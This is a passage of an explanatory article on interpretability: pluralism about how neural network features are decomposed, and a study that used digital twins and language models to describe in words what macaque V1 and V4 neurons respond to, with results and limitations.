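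Researchers had further evidence that large language models use such structure. After giving a model the sentence "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could change its activity so that it behaved as though it had been given "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". The model must therefore keep track of which noun the adjective belongs to, whatever the best description of the positions is.

Williams and colleagues argue against assuming that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists can explain an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only correct level. They suggest judging an account of a network by how well it helps us understand, predict and change what the network does, which may depend on our purpose. They also recommend separating two questions that people conflate when they use the word "feature": what a network represents (the contents),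 and which of its internal states represent it (the vehicles).

That distinction removes some of the apparent conflict between dictionaries. Two autoencoders can divide the same activity into different vehicles without implying different answers about whether the network distinguishes, say, French from German. But two explanations do conflict if one predicts that removing a direction will stop the model from recognising French and the other predicts that it won't, and we can test this by experiment. Pluralism is most convincing where no such experiment could distinguish between the explanations, as with the two accounts of P.

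### Describing a monkey's neurons in words

Researchers have now applied methods for describing artificial networks to the brain. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes in English what neurons respond to in two areas of the macaque visual system, V1 (the first cortical stage) and V4 (an intermediate stage). The study used "digital twins", which are artificial networks trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to images.

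For each neuron, the twin predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs. A language model read detailed captions of the 15 photographs with the strongest predicted responses and described what they had in common. For neurons that were active enough at rest, it did the same with the 15 weakest. An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the researchers adjusted their size, angle and position to suit the neuron. Pictures made from a good description should also produce extreme responses.

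| Area and predicted effect | Neurons | Pictures made from the description | Random pictures, adjusted in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, response above the 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, response below the 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, response above the 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, response below the 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The last two columns give the share of neurons for which the best picture reached the threshold. V1 descriptions mostly concerned the angle, fineness and contrast of edges, which neuroscientists already knew matter there. V4 descriptions combined shape, colour and texture. One neuron, for example, responded to round, glossy, eye-like forms. The features that suppress V1 neurons were much harder to describe, perhaps because suppression depends on details of a pattern for which English has no good terms.

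Lad and colleagues also tested whether neurons with similar responses preferred similar pictures. In V4, the similarity between neurons' responses had a correlation of 0.52 with the similarity between their preferred pictures, as measured by a vision network, and 0.36 with the similarity between captions of those pictures. The captions therefore preserved some of the pattern of similarities but lost part of what the pictures contained.

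The new pictures were tested only on the digital twin, not on the live neurons. The twin was also used to select the photographs behind each description, so an error in how it modeled a neuron could make the description wrong in the same way, and the description could still pass the test. The descriptions also cover only the extremes of each neuron's responses. A neuron that responds most strongly to eyes may respond moderately to many other things, and those responses could matter to whatever receives its signals.

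A verbal description of a neuron is easier to apply to another brain than a list of its firing rates. Researchers could describe neurons in one monkey, look for neurons in a second monkey that fit the same descriptions, and show both animals the same new pictures. If the matched neurons responded alike, both animals would have cells that respond to the same visual property, even if the cells were in different places. The researchers would still have to stimulate the cells to learn whether the two brains use them in the same way.
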